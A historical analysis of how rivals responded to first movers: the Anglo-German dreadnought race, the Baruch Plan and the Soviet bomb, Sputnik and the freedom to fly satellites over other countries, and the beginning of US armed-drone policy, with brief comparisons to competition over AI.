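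The Admiralty looked for confirmation from Sir Trevor Dawson, a former naval officer at the arms manufacturer Vickers who also gathered intelligence. When a shipyard in Danzig refused to let him in, he walked onto the ice in front of it and saw workers building the keel of a large battleship weeks ahead of schedule.

Germany's published timetable would have given it 13 dreadnoughts by the spring of 1912. The Admiralty now expected Germany to have 17 by then and thought 21 possible, while Britain would have 18. The navy's senior admirals made it known that they would resign if the government ignored them, and the public took up the slogan "We want eight and we won't wait." Britain had ordered two dreadnoughts in 1908 and ordered eight for 1909, counting both battleships and battlecruisers, which were faster but had thinner armour.

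Germany actually had ten by the spring of 1912. Seligmann shows that the Admiralty had largely correct information but drew the wrong conclusion from it. Tirpitz admitted in March 1909 that he had promised the two contracts early, but said he had done so to get a better price and that the delivery dates had not changed. Neither ship entered service early. German yards still took 36 to 40 months to complete a large warship, partly because the procurement system was cumbersome and the monopoly supplier of armour delivered late. British intelligence had studied Germany's impressive factories closely but had largely overlooked these bottlenecks.

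As early as August 1908, Fisher offered an innocent explanation, writing that Germany might begin an extra ship because its dockyards were short of work. But Tirpitz had denied ordering ships ahead of schedule, and after that the British put little trust in his assurances. Fisher told a royal secretary that "we must have a large margin against lying!" Seligmann's evidence makes it unlikely that the Admiralty exaggerated the danger to get money, which some historians suspect it did. Officers expressed the same fears in private letters, and an internal naval publication still treated the early contracts as fact in 1913.

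The episode is a clear example of the security dilemma. Germany's early contracts, whatever their purpose, led Britain to order so many ships that Germany fell further behind.

### From failed talks to a tolerated ratio

Britain and Germany tried several times to negotiate. The best-known attempt came in February 1912, when the British war minister, Richard Haldane, visited Berlin while Germany was preparing another navy law. The talks failed. Bönker thinks these talks never had a chance. Britain wanted to keep clear superiority at a lower price, while Tirpitz could block any agreement that limited his fleet. According to Maurer (2014), German leaders also wanted a political understanding with Britain before discussing limits.

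Winston Churchill, who had become the navy's political head in October 1911, then combined a public threat with a public offer. In March 1912 he told Parliament that Britain would build two capital ships for every one that Germany added to its programme. He also proposed a "naval holiday", a year without new construction. If Germany dropped the three ships it planned for 1913, Britain would drop five. Germany turned this down, and Churchill's two further attempts in 1913 also failed. Kaiser Wilhelm II replied that such an arrangement was possible only between allies.

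By then Germany was struggling to pay for the race. Maurer reports that its naval budget nearly doubled between 1908 and 1912, while Britain's rose by just over 40%. Britain's Liberal government raised new taxes to pay for its ships, even though this caused a constitutional crisis. Germany's political system made new taxes harder to pass, and its treasury secretary resigned in 1912 rather than accept more naval spending.

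Germany also had to prepare for a land war against France and Russia, which were allies. Critics inside and outside the government wanted to put the army first again, and the army received large increases in 1912 and 1913. In the spring of 1913, Tirpitz complained that the "immense demands" the new defence proposals made on taxpayers were making parliament more receptive to Churchill's proposed naval holiday.

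Tirpitz told a parliamentary committee that he could accept a ratio of ten German ships to sixteen British ones, which Churchill had proposed the year before. The Churchill Archives Centre (1913) dates the speech to 6 February 1913. The authorised summary in The Spectator limits the statement to "the next few years". A semi-official German newspaper quickly reassured supporters of the navy, according to a press report in Papers Past's *Germany and Britain*. When a member of the British Parliament asked whether the costly competition could now end, the reply in Hansard's *Great Britain and Germany* welcomed the friendly tone of the German discussions but made no promises.

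Tirpitz conceded less than the word "inferior" suggests. The table compares the ratio he accepted to those in his original plan and in the fleets of 1914. The last two rows count dreadnought battleships and battlecruisers.

| Measure | Germany | Britain | German strength as a share of British |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratio planned under the early navy laws (Bönker) | 2 | 3 | 67% |
| Ratio accepted in 1913 (The Spectator) | 10 | 16 | 63% |
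| Ships at the outbreak of war (Abbatiello) | 17 | 29 | 59% |
| Ships in service or under construction in 1914 (Bönker) | 26 | 45 | 58% |

The 1913 ratio was close to what Tirpitz had always wanted and better than what Germany achieved, and it would have let him keep building. There was a stronger sign in the spring of 1914 that British superiority was discouraging him. Although the Kaiser still wanted more ships, Tirpitz concluded, according to Maurer, that building them would be counterproductive because it would only help Churchill keep Britain ahead.

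### What Britain's victory depended on

Britain eventually persuaded Tirpitz that he couldn't catch up, but it had to outbuild Germany for years to do so, and Germany's need for a large army helped. A rival that gives up one race can still be dangerous, because it may become more willing to gamble elsewhere. Bönker argues that losing the naval race added to German leaders' panic about their country's future as a world power, and that this panic was a necessary condition for their brinkmanship in July 1914, though he doesn't think the race caused the decision for war.

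Britain had time to win the race because dreadnoughts took so long to build. Germany had its own within three years, but too few to match the British fleet. Each additional ship took a German yard about three years and required more money from parliament, so Britain could respond before the gap closed. If a rival can copy a capability in months and at low cost, the first mover doesn't have years to exhaust that rival. A first mover in AI might still have more computing power to run its systems, but we can't tell from the naval race whether that would discourage a rival that already had the same capability.

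The race also provides almost no evidence about whether rivals accept a first mover's rules of use. Britain wanted Germany to have fewer battleships, and neither the holiday nor the ratio restricted how Germany could use the ones it had.

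## The American atomic monopoly and the Baruch Plan, 1945 to 1949

The United States destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki with atomic bombs in August 1945 and remained the only country with the bomb until the Soviet Union tested one in August 1949. Atomic energy was dual-use, since uranium and plutonium can fuel either a power station or a bomb. Britain had not proposed rules for dreadnoughts, but the United States proposed rules for using atomic energy less than a year after the bombings and offered to give up its own bombs as part of them.

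### The scientists' warning

Some of the people working on the bomb expected its use to start a race. In June 1945, seven scientists at the Chicago laboratory of the Manhattan Project, the secret American programme to build the bomb, warned the American government of this in *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945). They argued that secrecy couldn't protect the country's lead for more than a few years, because Soviet physicists had understood the basic science by 1940. The United States couldn't corner the world's uranium either, since the Soviet Union covered a fifth of the earth's land and probably had large deposits. A bigger stockpile wouldn't keep the United States safe, because an enemy with fewer bombs might still be tempted to strike first. Without an international agreement, they expected the race to begin no later than "the morning after" the first demonstration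 of the bomb. Other countries might then overcome the American head start in three or four years and draw level in eight to ten.

Franck and colleagues thought the chances of an agreement depended on how the world learned about the bomb. If the United States used it on Japan without warning, other governments would find it hard to believe that the United States wanted to abolish it. They suggested first demonstrating the bomb on a desert or a barren island, in front of representatives of the United Nations. If an agreement was impossible, they argued, the United States should delay revealing the bomb and extend its lead, so that other countries would join the race reluctantly and without knowing for certain that such a weapon worked.

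The forecast of three or four years was accurate. But the argument for delay depended on other governments having to guess about the American programme, and the Soviet government already knew about it.

### What Hiroshima changed in Moscow

The Soviet bomb programme began almost three years before Hiroshima. In September 1942, Stalin's State Defense Committee issued *Decree No. 2352*, which ordered the Academy of Sciences to resume uranium research and report by April 1943 on whether a bomb was possible. Soviet scientists and intelligence reports about British and American work had prompted Stalin to start the programme, according to the Wilson Center Digital Archive's *Kurchatov, Igor V*. The programme was small. *Kurchatov Institute for science of the Great Victory* (Kovalchuk, Fedoseeva and Yatsishina, 2025) reports that the physicist Igor Kurchatov began with 20 kilograms of uranium,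 two lathes and 30,000 roubles. In 1944 his laboratory employed about 100 people, including support staff.

Kurchatov learned from Soviet intelligence material how far behind he was. In September 1944, after studying 3,000 pages of new documents, Kurchatov (1944) wrote to Lavrenti Beria, the head of the secret police, that the state of the Soviet work was "completely unsatisfactory". Days later, the state security commissar, Merkulov (1944), assured Beria that his agency was still gathering details of foreign uranium research. Stalin's committee put Beria in charge of the uranium work that December, and in May 1945 it ordered an increase in uranium production. Kovalchuk and colleagues estimate that intelligence saved the programme about a year.

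On 20 August 1945, two weeks after Hiroshima, the Soviet State Defense Committee set up by decree a Special Committee under Beria to build the bomb. It was to direct the research, create the necessary industry, and find uranium at home and in countries such as Bulgaria and Czechoslovakia. It had its own budget, and no outside organisation could interfere with the work or ask about it without special permission. Under the same decree, Beria was also to organise foreign intelligence on atomic bombs. At a meeting in January 1946, Stalin told Kurchatov to work "on a Russian scale" and not to look for the cheapest methods, according to Kurchatov's handwritten notes (1946). *The Soviet Atomic Bomb*, a research report based on Russian publications, describes the project as the top national priority after the American bombings.

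Hiroshima therefore accelerated a programme that already existed. The new committee, budget and powers departed clearly from its earlier path, and their timing makes the bombing the most likely trigger. The programme would probably have sped up somewhat anyway. The end of the war with Germany in May had freed people and factories, and spies inside the Manhattan Project could have told Moscow that the bomb worked even if the United States had never used it. Kovalchuk and colleagues claim that Soviet leaders saw their own country as the likely next target. In the spiral model, this kind of fear drives arms races. However, Kovalchuk and colleagues work at a Russian state institute and present the Soviet bomb as a shield that saved the world.

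The bombing also led Britain to restart its own atomic bomb project, as Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) note in *International Control of Powerful Technology*. Britain had paused the project during the war and joined the Manhattan Project as a junior partner. It wanted its own bomb even though it was a close American ally with little reason to fear an American attack.

The United States made the bomb easier to copy by publishing the Smyth Report, a semi-technical account of how it had built the weapon, on 12 August 1945. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, supported publication to justify the project's cost and to set limits on what people could discuss in public. He thought the report would be of little use to the Soviet Union, but the Soviet secret police had it translated and printed 30,000 copies. Soviet readers compared the first two editions and noticed that the second left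 out a reference to an unexpected problem in the American reactors.

### The American proposal

Officials in Washington were soon discussing how to put atomic energy under international control. In November 1945, Vannevar Bush, who had run wartime scientific research, proposed three stages. Countries would first share basic science, then accept inspections while exchanging more sensitive information. Finally, the United States would convert its bombs to peaceful uses. James Byrnes, the Secretary of State, had hoped the bomb would give him leverage with the Soviets. When it didn't, he adopted a version of Bush's plan. In December, Stalin agreed to create a United Nations Atomic Energy Commission to study the problem.

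The Acheson-Lilienthal Report of March 1946 supplied the details. A group of consultants led by J. Robert Oppenheimer, a leading Manhattan Project physicist, prepared it for a committee under Dean Acheson, then Under Secretary of State, and David Lilienthal, who had run a large public power company. The consultants thought that inspections alone couldn't keep atomic energy peaceful, so they proposed a new international Atomic Development Authority. It would own the world's uranium mines and refineries and would be the only body allowed to carry out "dangerous" activities, meaning those with military applications. It would supply countries with fuel for power stations after "denaturing" it so that nobody could turn it into a bomb, which the consultants wrongly believed was possible. It would also spread its facilities among countries, so that none would have a large advantage if the system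 collapsed.

Under this plan, the United States and the Soviet Union would disclose information and hand over their facilities in stages. The United States would hand over its bombs last, and the report set no date for it to stop making more.

President Truman then chose Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Congress trusted, to represent the United States on the Commission. Baruch reduced the Authority's role so that private companies could mine and refine uranium. He also added automatic punishment for violations and removed the right of the Security Council's five permanent members to veto that punishment. Under his plan, the United States guaranteed that it would eliminate its stockpile once the Authority could ensure that nobody else could build a bomb (Carnegie Endowment, 2005).

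Baruch presented his plan on 14 June 1946. Five days later, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, replied with a plan that reversed the order.

| Issue | Baruch Plan | Gromyko Plan |
|---|---|---|
| First step | Countries reveal their atomic resources in a survey | Countries ban the production and use of atomic weapons |
| American bombs | The United States gives them up last | The United States destroys them within three months of the treaty taking effect |
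| Control | An international authority owns or manages dangerous activities and inspects or licenses the rest | Two committees under the Security Council oversee exchanges of information and compliance |
| Punishment | Swift international action, possibly including atomic attack | Each country sets penalties in its own law |
| Veto | Does not apply to atomic matters | Applies to atomic matters |

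### Why neither side thought the other's plan was safe

Baruch's plan required the Soviet Union to reveal its secrets at the start. A survey would show where its uranium and atomic facilities were, which would help the United States attack them. The United States could also take this information and then abandon the process, having given up very little. Henry Wallace, the American Secretary of Commerce, made this criticism at the time, observing that the Soviet Union had only two things to bargain with, American ignorance of its scientific progress and of its uranium. Baruch was asking it to give up both before the United States decided whether to continue.

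Soviet officials also doubted that the Authority would be neutral. Dmitrii Skobel'tsyn, a physicist who advised their delegation, expected any controlling body to be American in practice. The newspaper *Pravda* asked why the United States could go on making bombs while the Authority was being set up. Baruch's plan required the Soviet Union to give up its own programme and trust later American governments to keep the promise to disarm. This is an example of the credible-commitment problem. As in the earlier worked example, such an offer is worth little to a rival that expects to succeed on its own.

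Gromyko's plan posed the opposite problem for the United States, which would have had to destroy its bombs within months, before anyone could be sure that the Soviet Union wasn't secretly building some. The United States was also sending its soldiers home while a much larger Soviet army remained in Europe. According to the history by OSTI, the US Energy Department's technical information office, this is why Washington refused to surrender its atomic deterrent without adequate controls.

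The conflict over sequence was hard to resolve because inspections thorough enough to reassure the Americans would also have revealed Soviet targets to bomb. Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that any monitoring scheme could have given the United States enough information without seeming to threaten the Soviet Union's survival.

Baruch spent much of his effort on the veto, which probably mattered less. Acheson, Wallace and the columnist Walter Lippmann pointed out that the only real sanction against a great power that broke the treaty was war. The other countries could go to war even if the violator vetoed a resolution. But Baruch had told the American public that the issue was vital, which left him little room to compromise.

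The Soviet position on inspection softened in the autumn, at least on paper. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* (2020), by the historian David Holloway, describes Skobel'tsyn's complaint in October that Moscow appeared to oppose verification altogether. Foreign Minister Vyacheslav Molotov then proposed permanent international control with special inspection bodies inside the Security Council system, and Stalin approved. Molotov's proposal still left the veto in place. At the end of December, the Commission voted ten to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, to approve a report containing Baruch's proposals. The plan went no further because the Soviet Union could block it in the Security Council.

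### Building bombs during the talks

Neither country paused its programme while negotiating. In July 1946, the United States exploded two atomic bombs at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific to study their effects on ships. The first test came less than three weeks after Baruch's speech and can't have reassured anyone who already doubted that the United States meant to disarm.

The USSR Council of Ministers (1946) had issued an order in April to create a bomb-design bureau. On 21 June, two days after Gromyko called for a ban on atomic weapons, the Council of Ministers' *On Development of Soviet Atomic Weapons* (1946) assigned that bureau to work on copies of both American designs. Kurchatov's team finished assembling the first Soviet reactor and started it up on 25 December, days before the Commission's vote.

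The American atomic arsenal was smaller than it looked from outside. The United States had about two bombs at the end of 1945 and nine in the middle of 1946. Zaidi and Dafoe give 13 for the end of 1947, 50 for 1948 and more than 100 for 1949. The military also had trouble assembling and delivering the bombs. American officials worried that negotiations might reveal how few they had, so the small stockpile was itself a reason for secrecy.

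### Why the monopoly did not stop the Soviet programme

Historians cited by Zaidi and Dafoe think Stalin was not especially afraid of the bomb or of an arms race. He expected to catch up, and to rely on his large conventional forces until then. The United States might have used its bombs if the Soviet Union had invaded Western Europe, but it never threatened to use them if the Soviets built a reactor. The monopoly may have helped deter an invasion, but that gave Stalin no reason to stop building a bomb.

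American officials also overestimated how long their lead would last. Bush and his colleague James Conant had warned in 1944 that other countries could catch up within four years. But Groves thought the Soviet Union lacked the industry, skills and high-grade uranium, and military planners assumed in one American war plan that the monopoly would probably last until 1956. This confidence made an arms race look winnable and concessions unnecessary. The Soviet effort was much larger than these officials imagined. One historian estimates that it cost more in absolute terms than the Manhattan Project.

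### The case for attacking first

The United States had a strong motive to act before the Soviet Union had the bomb, since its advantage would shrink afterwards. James Forrestal, the Secretary of Defense, wrote in 1947 that the years before any other power could attack with weapons of mass destruction were "our years of opportunity." Generals including Henry Arnold, Carl Spaatz and Curtis LeMay favoured using force to keep the bomb from the Soviet Union. In a 1949 book, the military analyst George Eliot proposed making Moscow choose between the Baruch Plan and atomic attacks on its nuclear facilities. The philosopher Bertrand Russell, who was known as a pacifist, called for the United States to threaten war. A listener recalled that in one speech Russell argued for a nuclear attack on the Soviet Union before it had its own bomb.

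Truman didn't attack the Soviet Union, and the military obstacles alone might have stopped him. American planners had few bombs and didn't know where to find many of the Soviet atomic sites, which were scattered over a huge country. A limited strike would probably have led to a general war. The Soviet army still had 175 divisions after demobilisation, while the Western powers had fewer than 800,000 troops in Germany, Austria and the rest of Western Europe, not counting Britain. War planners expected Soviet forces to overrun Europe and hold it for at least a year. Zaidi and Dafoe put the likely Soviet deaths in the millions, although they say they have no clear source for the casualty estimates.

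American voters were tired of war and wanted their soldiers home, and some policymakers thought an unprovoked attack would violate the country's principles. Many officials believed alliances and economic aid to Europe could contain Soviet expansion. Because they expected the monopoly to last for years, they saw little need to hurry. Public support for preventive war grew noticeably only after 1950, when the Soviet Union already had the bomb.

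Zaidi and Dafoe think a preventive strike could have become a realistic option if American leaders had been more alarmed about Soviet progress and had known where the Soviet facilities were. Knowing the locations seems more important, because in 1947 even an American government that correctly predicted the Soviet test would have had only 13 bombs and a poor list of targets.

### Would Stalin have accepted any terms?

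The Franck Report argued that the main obstacle to an agreement was a lack of trust, not a lack of desire, since every great power had cities to lose. The Acheson-Lilienthal consultants also seem to have sincerely believed that their plan could work. If they were right, the United States might have done better to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb before Hiroshima, as the Danish physicist Niels Bohr urged Roosevelt to do in 1944, and to offer early in the process to stop making bombs.

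Holloway is more pessimistic. He points out that Stalin had launched a crash programme before the talks began and wanted to deny the United States any political benefit from its monopoly. Criticising the Baruch Plan while offering a reasoned alternative served this purpose even if no agreement followed. Holloway also cites Gromyko, who was sure forty years later that Stalin would never have abandoned the Soviet bomb. Gromyko added that Stalin knew Truman wouldn't give up his bombs either.

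Gromyko knew Stalin's diplomacy well, but he was recalling it decades later, and the cables from 1946 show only what Stalin let his diplomats propose. The decision to copy both American bombs while Gromyko was calling for a ban is better evidence. It shows that Stalin wasn't counting on the talks, although a government that hoped for an agreement might also have kept working on bombs as a precaution, as the United States did.

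Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that any one of several causes would probably have been enough to make the talks fail, including the problem of sequence, conflicts over Europe and Iran, and weak support in both capitals. They find that by the middle of 1946 American officials had given up hope of agreement and were negotiating for propaganda, as the Soviets were. A deal would probably have required a radically different situation, such as equal military power or a more accommodating Soviet leader. They acknowledge that historians have written much less about the Soviet side.

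No one offered Stalin a plan under which the United States would stop producing bombs before the Soviet Union had to reveal its secrets, so the claim that he would have refused any terms remains untested. The evidence suggests he would probably have refused that plan too. But the terms the United States did offer would have been unattractive even to a less suspicious leader.

### The hydrogen bomb

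After the Soviet test of August 1949, it was the United States that had to respond. It was considering a hydrogen bomb, which can be hundreds of times more powerful than the bomb that destroyed Hiroshima. In October, a committee of scientific advisers under Oppenheimer recommended against a crash programme. Two of its members, the physicists Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, proposed inviting other countries to join a pledge not to develop the weapon. They expected that any country that broke the pledge would have to test its bomb, and that others could detect the explosion. Truman instead announced in January 1950 that work on the weapon would continue.

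This pledge would have avoided the worst problem of the Baruch Plan, because neither side had a hydrogen bomb to give up and nobody would have needed to inspect Soviet factories. Detecting tests was also feasible. The United States had detected the 1949 Soviet test from airborne radioactive debris, and a 1955 Soviet report listed by the Wilson Center Digital Archive identified American hydrogen explosions from debris collected by aircraft. But the pledge would not have stopped laboratory work, so a country could have prepared in secret and tested when ready.

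The Soviet Union was already working on the hydrogen bomb before Truman's announcement. The physicist Andrei Sakharov, who joined that work in 1948, later wrote that Stalin would have seen American restraint as either a trick or a sign of weakness, and would have continued regardless. The United States tested a hydrogen device in November 1952. The Soviet Union tested a less powerful thermonuclear bomb in August 1953 and one comparable in design to the American weapons in November 1955. Stalin died in March 1953, so an American pledge of restraint in 1950 might have lasted long enough for the United States to find out whether his successors would match it.

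## Sputnik and the right to fly satellites over other countries, 1955 to 1967

Eleven years after the Soviet Union turned down the Baruch Plan, it launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. The launch helped establish the rule that a country may fly satellites over other countries without their permission. The United States spent heavily to catch up, but it welcomed this rule. American officials had been trying to establish it since 1955 because they wanted to photograph the Soviet Union from space.

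### An unsettled question of law

Each country controls the airspace above its territory, so a foreign aircraft needs permission to enter. Before Sputnik, nobody had settled how high this control extended. Until then, there was no real need to distinguish air law from space law, according to a paper on space law released by the NRO, the American spy satellite agency. *Artificial Satellites*, an article published in the American Journal of International Law before the launch, reports Wilfred Jenks's view that basic astronomical facts made national sovereignty over outer space meaningless. He and another lawyer, Professor Cooper, thought outer space was most like the high seas, which are open to all countries' ships. These opinions didn't bind any government, so the first country to find a satellite overhead could still have protested.

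The right to fly satellites over other countries mattered to the United States because it knew so little about Soviet forces. President Eisenhower was preoccupied with the danger of a surprise nuclear attack, according to Hall's *Origins of U.S. Space Policy*, yet his intelligence officers were still searching captured German files for aerial photographs taken in the early 1940s. In January 1956 the Air Force began releasing 516 camera balloons in Western Europe to drift across the Soviet Union. It recovered the cameras from only 44 of them, and a picture was as likely to show clouds or forest as an airfield. The Soviet government protested strongly, and Eisenhower cancelled the programme within weeks.

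In 1954 RAND estimated that a reconnaissance satellite system could take 30 million pictures a year, as many as the Air Force's photographic archive had gathered from all sources in 25 years. But the satellites would have to fly over the Soviet Union.

### A scientific satellite as a test case

In February 1955, a panel of scientists advising Eisenhower on surprise attack suggested launching a small scientific satellite first, to establish the "freedom of space" for later military satellites. Donald Quarles, an assistant secretary of defence, drafted a policy along these lines, which Eisenhower approved on 27 May as the National Security Council's *NSC 5520* (1955).

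The United States planned to launch a satellite weighing 5 to 10 pounds during the International Geophysical Year, a worldwide scientific programme running from July 1957 to December 1958. Officials had found no legal obstacle, and they described the satellite as a test of the right to fly satellites over other countries. They also decided that the United States must do nothing to imply that it needed those countries' consent. Asking permission would have undermined the right even if every government had agreed. Officials therefore meant the launch to be a fait accompli, though a mild one, since the satellite would threaten nobody and would produce scientific data.

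The scientists involved wanted openness for their own reasons. The U.S. National Committee for the International Geophysical Year's *Summary Minutes of the Eighth Meeting* (1955) record that they intended to let other participating countries inspect the satellite and track it in flight. When the White House announced the project in July 1955, *Statement by James C. Hagerty* (1955) presented it as the American contribution to the Geophysical Year and did not mention reconnaissance.

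Quarles wanted to be sure that a scientific satellite reached orbit first, so in November 1956, when he was Secretary of the Air Force, he forbade the service to build a military satellite, or even a mock-up, without his personal permission. After General Bernard Schriever gave a speech about space in February 1957, the Pentagon told him not to use the word again.

This caution risked letting the Soviet Union launch first. Nelson Rockefeller, a special assistant to Eisenhower, had warned in a memo attached to NSC 5520 that the prestige at stake made this "a race that we cannot afford to lose." The administration still gave the satellite a lower priority than missiles, and its estimated cost rose from $20 million to $100 million. In July 1957, the CIA director told Quarles that the Soviet Union could probably launch a satellite that year and would try to be first.

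### October 1957

Sputnik went into orbit on 4 October 1957. According to NASA, it passed over the United States twice, unnoticed, before Radio Moscow announced it. The Soviet Union had not asked any country's permission, and no government protested. On 8 October Quarles told Eisenhower that the Russians had "done us a good turn, unintentionally" by establishing the freedom of international space. Eisenhower then asked about the American reconnaissance satellite. Two days later, Quarles repeated to the National Security Council, according to its minutes, that the Soviets had been very helpful, because their satellite had flown over practically every country without a protest so far.

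Sputnik was probably a better test of the right to fly satellites over other countries than the one the Americans had planned. A technical annex to NSC 5520 discussed launching from Florida into an orbit that would go no further north than 35 degrees, just short of Soviet territory. The first American satellites, launched early in 1958, flew in orbits of this kind. The Soviet government had little reason to complain about satellites that never crossed its land, though Hall counts the absence of protests as further support for that right. Sputnik passed over both superpowers, and because it was Soviet, Moscow would find it awkward to claim later that such flights required consent.

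However, Sputnik carried radio transmitters, not cameras, and governments had known for two years that scientific satellites were coming. They could tolerate Sputnik without committing themselves to tolerating spy satellites.

### The American build-up

Eisenhower tried at first to avoid a race. On 9 October a reporter asked what he was going to do about the satellite and a reported Soviet test of an intercontinental missile. *The President's News Conference* (Eisenhower, 1957) records his reply that the two were related only indirectly. The next day he told the National Security Council that the country couldn't try to outdo the Russians in everything, and stressed that it was important to keep to the existing scientific programme.

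The public was much more alarmed. *Star of Hope*, a chapter in a book from Cornell University Press, describes a fear of surprise attack by Soviet missiles identical to the rocket that had launched Sputnik. The phrase "Sputnik moment", which commentators have since applied to several AI releases, comes from this alarm. In November the Soviet Union launched a second, much heavier satellite with a dog on board.

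By January 1958 Eisenhower had changed course and given the highest national priority to a list of missile and space programmes. According to Gleason's *Memorandum of Discussion at 352nd NSC Meeting*, these included the Atlas and Titan intercontinental missiles, three shorter-range missiles, missile defence and several satellites. The table shows other steps the United States took that year.

| Date in 1958 | Step | Scale |
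|---|---|---|
| 31 January | The Army launches Explorer 1, the first American satellite | The Defense Department had approved it after Sputnik as a backup to the Navy's project |
| February | Congress votes extra defence money, much of it for missiles | Nearly $1.3 billion |
| February | The Defense Department creates the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) | Temporary control of all American space projects |
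| July | Eisenhower signs the law creating NASA, a civilian space agency, which opens in October | About $330 million for its first year |
| September | The National Defense Education Act funds student loans and the teaching of science, mathematics and languages | About $1 billion over four years |

NASA's annual budget grew to more than $5 billion in the mid-1960s, but most of that growth came after President Kennedy decided in 1961 to send astronauts to the Moon.

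Not all of this was a response to Sputnik. The Air Force had been developing Atlas for years, and the 1955 panel on surprise attack had already recommended speeding it up. The Soviet missile test would probably have led to more spending on missiles even without Sputnik. The reconnaissance satellite is clearer evidence of counter-racing. In July 1957, the Defense Department had cut its funding so far that the work could proceed only as a study. After Sputnik, the programme received more money, and the administration approved earlier launches using a different rocket. James Killian, who had chaired the 1955 panel and had considered the satellite a "peripheral project", now supported it.

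In March 1959, the Secretary of Defense recommended changing the priority list again, according to the State Department's *Briefing Note for May 13 NSC Meeting*. He proposed removing the scientific satellites and adding two satellite programmes connected with reconnaissance, Sentry and Discoverer, and a project to put a person in orbit.

### From scientific satellites to spy satellites

American officials were careful to claim only rights that they would also grant to others. In May 1958 a sceptical congressman asked Quarles about Soviet reconnaissance satellites, and Quarles said that the United States would not object to them. The administration limited work on satellite interceptors, orbital bombers and other space weapons that might endanger free passage to studies. Two Air Force generals objected that the Soviet Union might develop such weapons anyway. ARPA told the Air Force to stop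 calling its reconnaissance satellite a "weapon system", to make diplomatic protests less effective.

In 1959 a United Nations committee accepted that spacecraft could pass over any territory, but only for "peaceful uses of outer space". The Soviet Union had boycotted the committee, and it disagreed with the United States about what "peaceful" meant. The Americans included defensive military activities, such as watching for an attack, but Soviet diplomats maintained that spying could not be peaceful.

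In August 1960 the United States recovered film from a reconnaissance satellite for the first time. This made it the first mover, and the Soviet Union had to respond. In 1962 the Soviet Union proposed that the United Nations declare intelligence gathering by satellite incompatible with the aims of space exploration. But it was developing its own spy satellites, and the first successful one flew that year. By the autumn of 1963 it had dropped its objection.

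That December the UN General Assembly unanimously adopted a declaration that all countries were free to explore and use outer space on an equal basis, and that none could claim any of it as territory. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 made these principles binding. The treaty bans nuclear weapons in orbit but not spy satellites. Its requirement of exclusively peaceful use applies to the Moon and other celestial bodies, not to orbits around the Earth.

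The timing suggests the Soviet Union changed its position because it had acquired the capability. Relations between the superpowers were also improving after the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, and in 1963 they agreed on a hotline and a partial ban on nuclear tests. Satellites could help with further agreements because they let each side check the other's weapons without the on-site inspections that had been a major obstacle to the Baruch Plan. It's hard to tell how much each reason mattered, but the Soviet Union both built the capability and accepted the rule.

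### Why the U-2 was never accepted

At a summit in Geneva in July 1955, Eisenhower proposed "Open Skies", under which the United States and the Soviet Union would let each other photograph their territory from the air. The Soviet leaders rejected this as an attempt to collect information about targets. A year later the United States began photographing the Soviet Union from the U-2 without Soviet consent. The aircraft flew above 70,000 feet, when no known fighter could operate above 50,000.

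The Soviet government protested the U-2 flights through diplomatic channels. On 1 May 1960 a Soviet missile brought down a U-2, and its pilot, Francis Gary Powers, was captured. A summit in Paris collapsed over the incident that month, and Eisenhower ended the flights. At the summit, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev reportedly said that he objected to aircraft and that anyone could photograph his country from satellites.

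The U-2 and the satellites had the same purpose, but the U-2 flights broke an existing rule, and Eisenhower considered them a grave violation of Soviet sovereignty. The Soviet Union wasn't flying similar missions over the United States, so it lost some of its secrecy and gained nothing in return. It could also shoot down a U-2 without giving up any freedom it wanted for its own aircraft.

Satellites were different because the Soviet Union wanted to fly them too. As the Earth turns beneath a satellite, most orbits pass over dozens of countries. A rule requiring consent would have given all those countries, including the United States, a veto over Soviet launches. To support such a rule, the Soviet Union would have had to condemn its own success with Sputnik and later give up its photographs from space.

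For a rival to accept a rule, it must expect to use the right it is granting, as well as being treated equally on paper. Open Skies treated both sides equally, but it offered little to the Soviet Union, a closed society, because the United States published so much about itself. Freedom of space was also easier to accept because it was a permission. The Soviet Union only had to stop objecting, whereas the Baruch Plan would have required it to stop building a bomb.

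### Was the Soviet Union simply unable to object?

A sceptic could argue that countries accepted satellites only because they couldn't shoot them down. The U-2 fits this view, since the Soviet Union did little more than protest the flights until it had a missile that could reach the aircraft. If so, the freedom of space might only describe what was technically possible.

The Soviet government protested against U-2 flights even when it could not yet shoot the planes down, so a lack of weapons alone does not explain why governments stayed quiet about satellites. The United States, at least, also lacked anti-satellite weapons partly by choice, because Eisenhower had held back work on satellite interceptors to protect the right to fly satellites over other countries.

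Both countries later acquired weapons that could destroy satellites. The United States had nuclear-armed anti-satellite missiles on Pacific islands by the mid-1960s, and the Soviet Union successfully tested an interceptor in 1968. Neither attacked the other's reconnaissance satellites. By then each had satellites to lose, so fear of retaliation may explain this restraint just as well as respect for the treaty does. The early lack of weapons probably gave the rule time to take hold, but it can't explain why the rule survived once the weapons existed.

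## Armed drones and rules for autonomous weapons, 2001 to 2026

The Soviet Union accepted satellite flights over its territory partly because it wanted to fly its own satellites over other countries. Armed drones later gave the United States another way to operate across borders. It claimed the freedom to strike suspected terrorists outside declared battlefields, and it restricted sales of large armed drones. Many states began carrying out drone strikes, mostly without adopting the American legal argument, and those that couldn't buy American drones bought them elsewhere. By 2026 the United States had abandoned much of its restriction on sales.

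### The American rules

The United States began firing missiles from drones in Afghanistan in October 2001. In November 2002 the CIA used one to kill al-Qaeda suspects in a car in Yemen, where the United States was not at war. By August 2022 it had carried out more than 14,000 drone strikes against suspected terrorists, according to Schwartz and Fuhrmann (2022), in *Do armed drones reduce terrorism?*

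American officials defended the strikes outside battlefields with two arguments. They said the country was in an armed conflict with al-Qaeda and its allies that continued wherever their fighters went. They also claimed a right of self-defence against imminent attack, which they said applied on the territory of any state "unwilling or unable" to deal with the threat. This second argument can be used to justify many strikes, because the government making it decides what counts as imminent and whether the other state is able to act. In 2013 President Obama added conditions, including near certainty that a strike would not harm civilians, but they were only policy, and his successor loosened them. PAX's *Unmanned Ambitions* describes a concern among human rights organisations and UN investigators that armed drones lower the threshold for using force.

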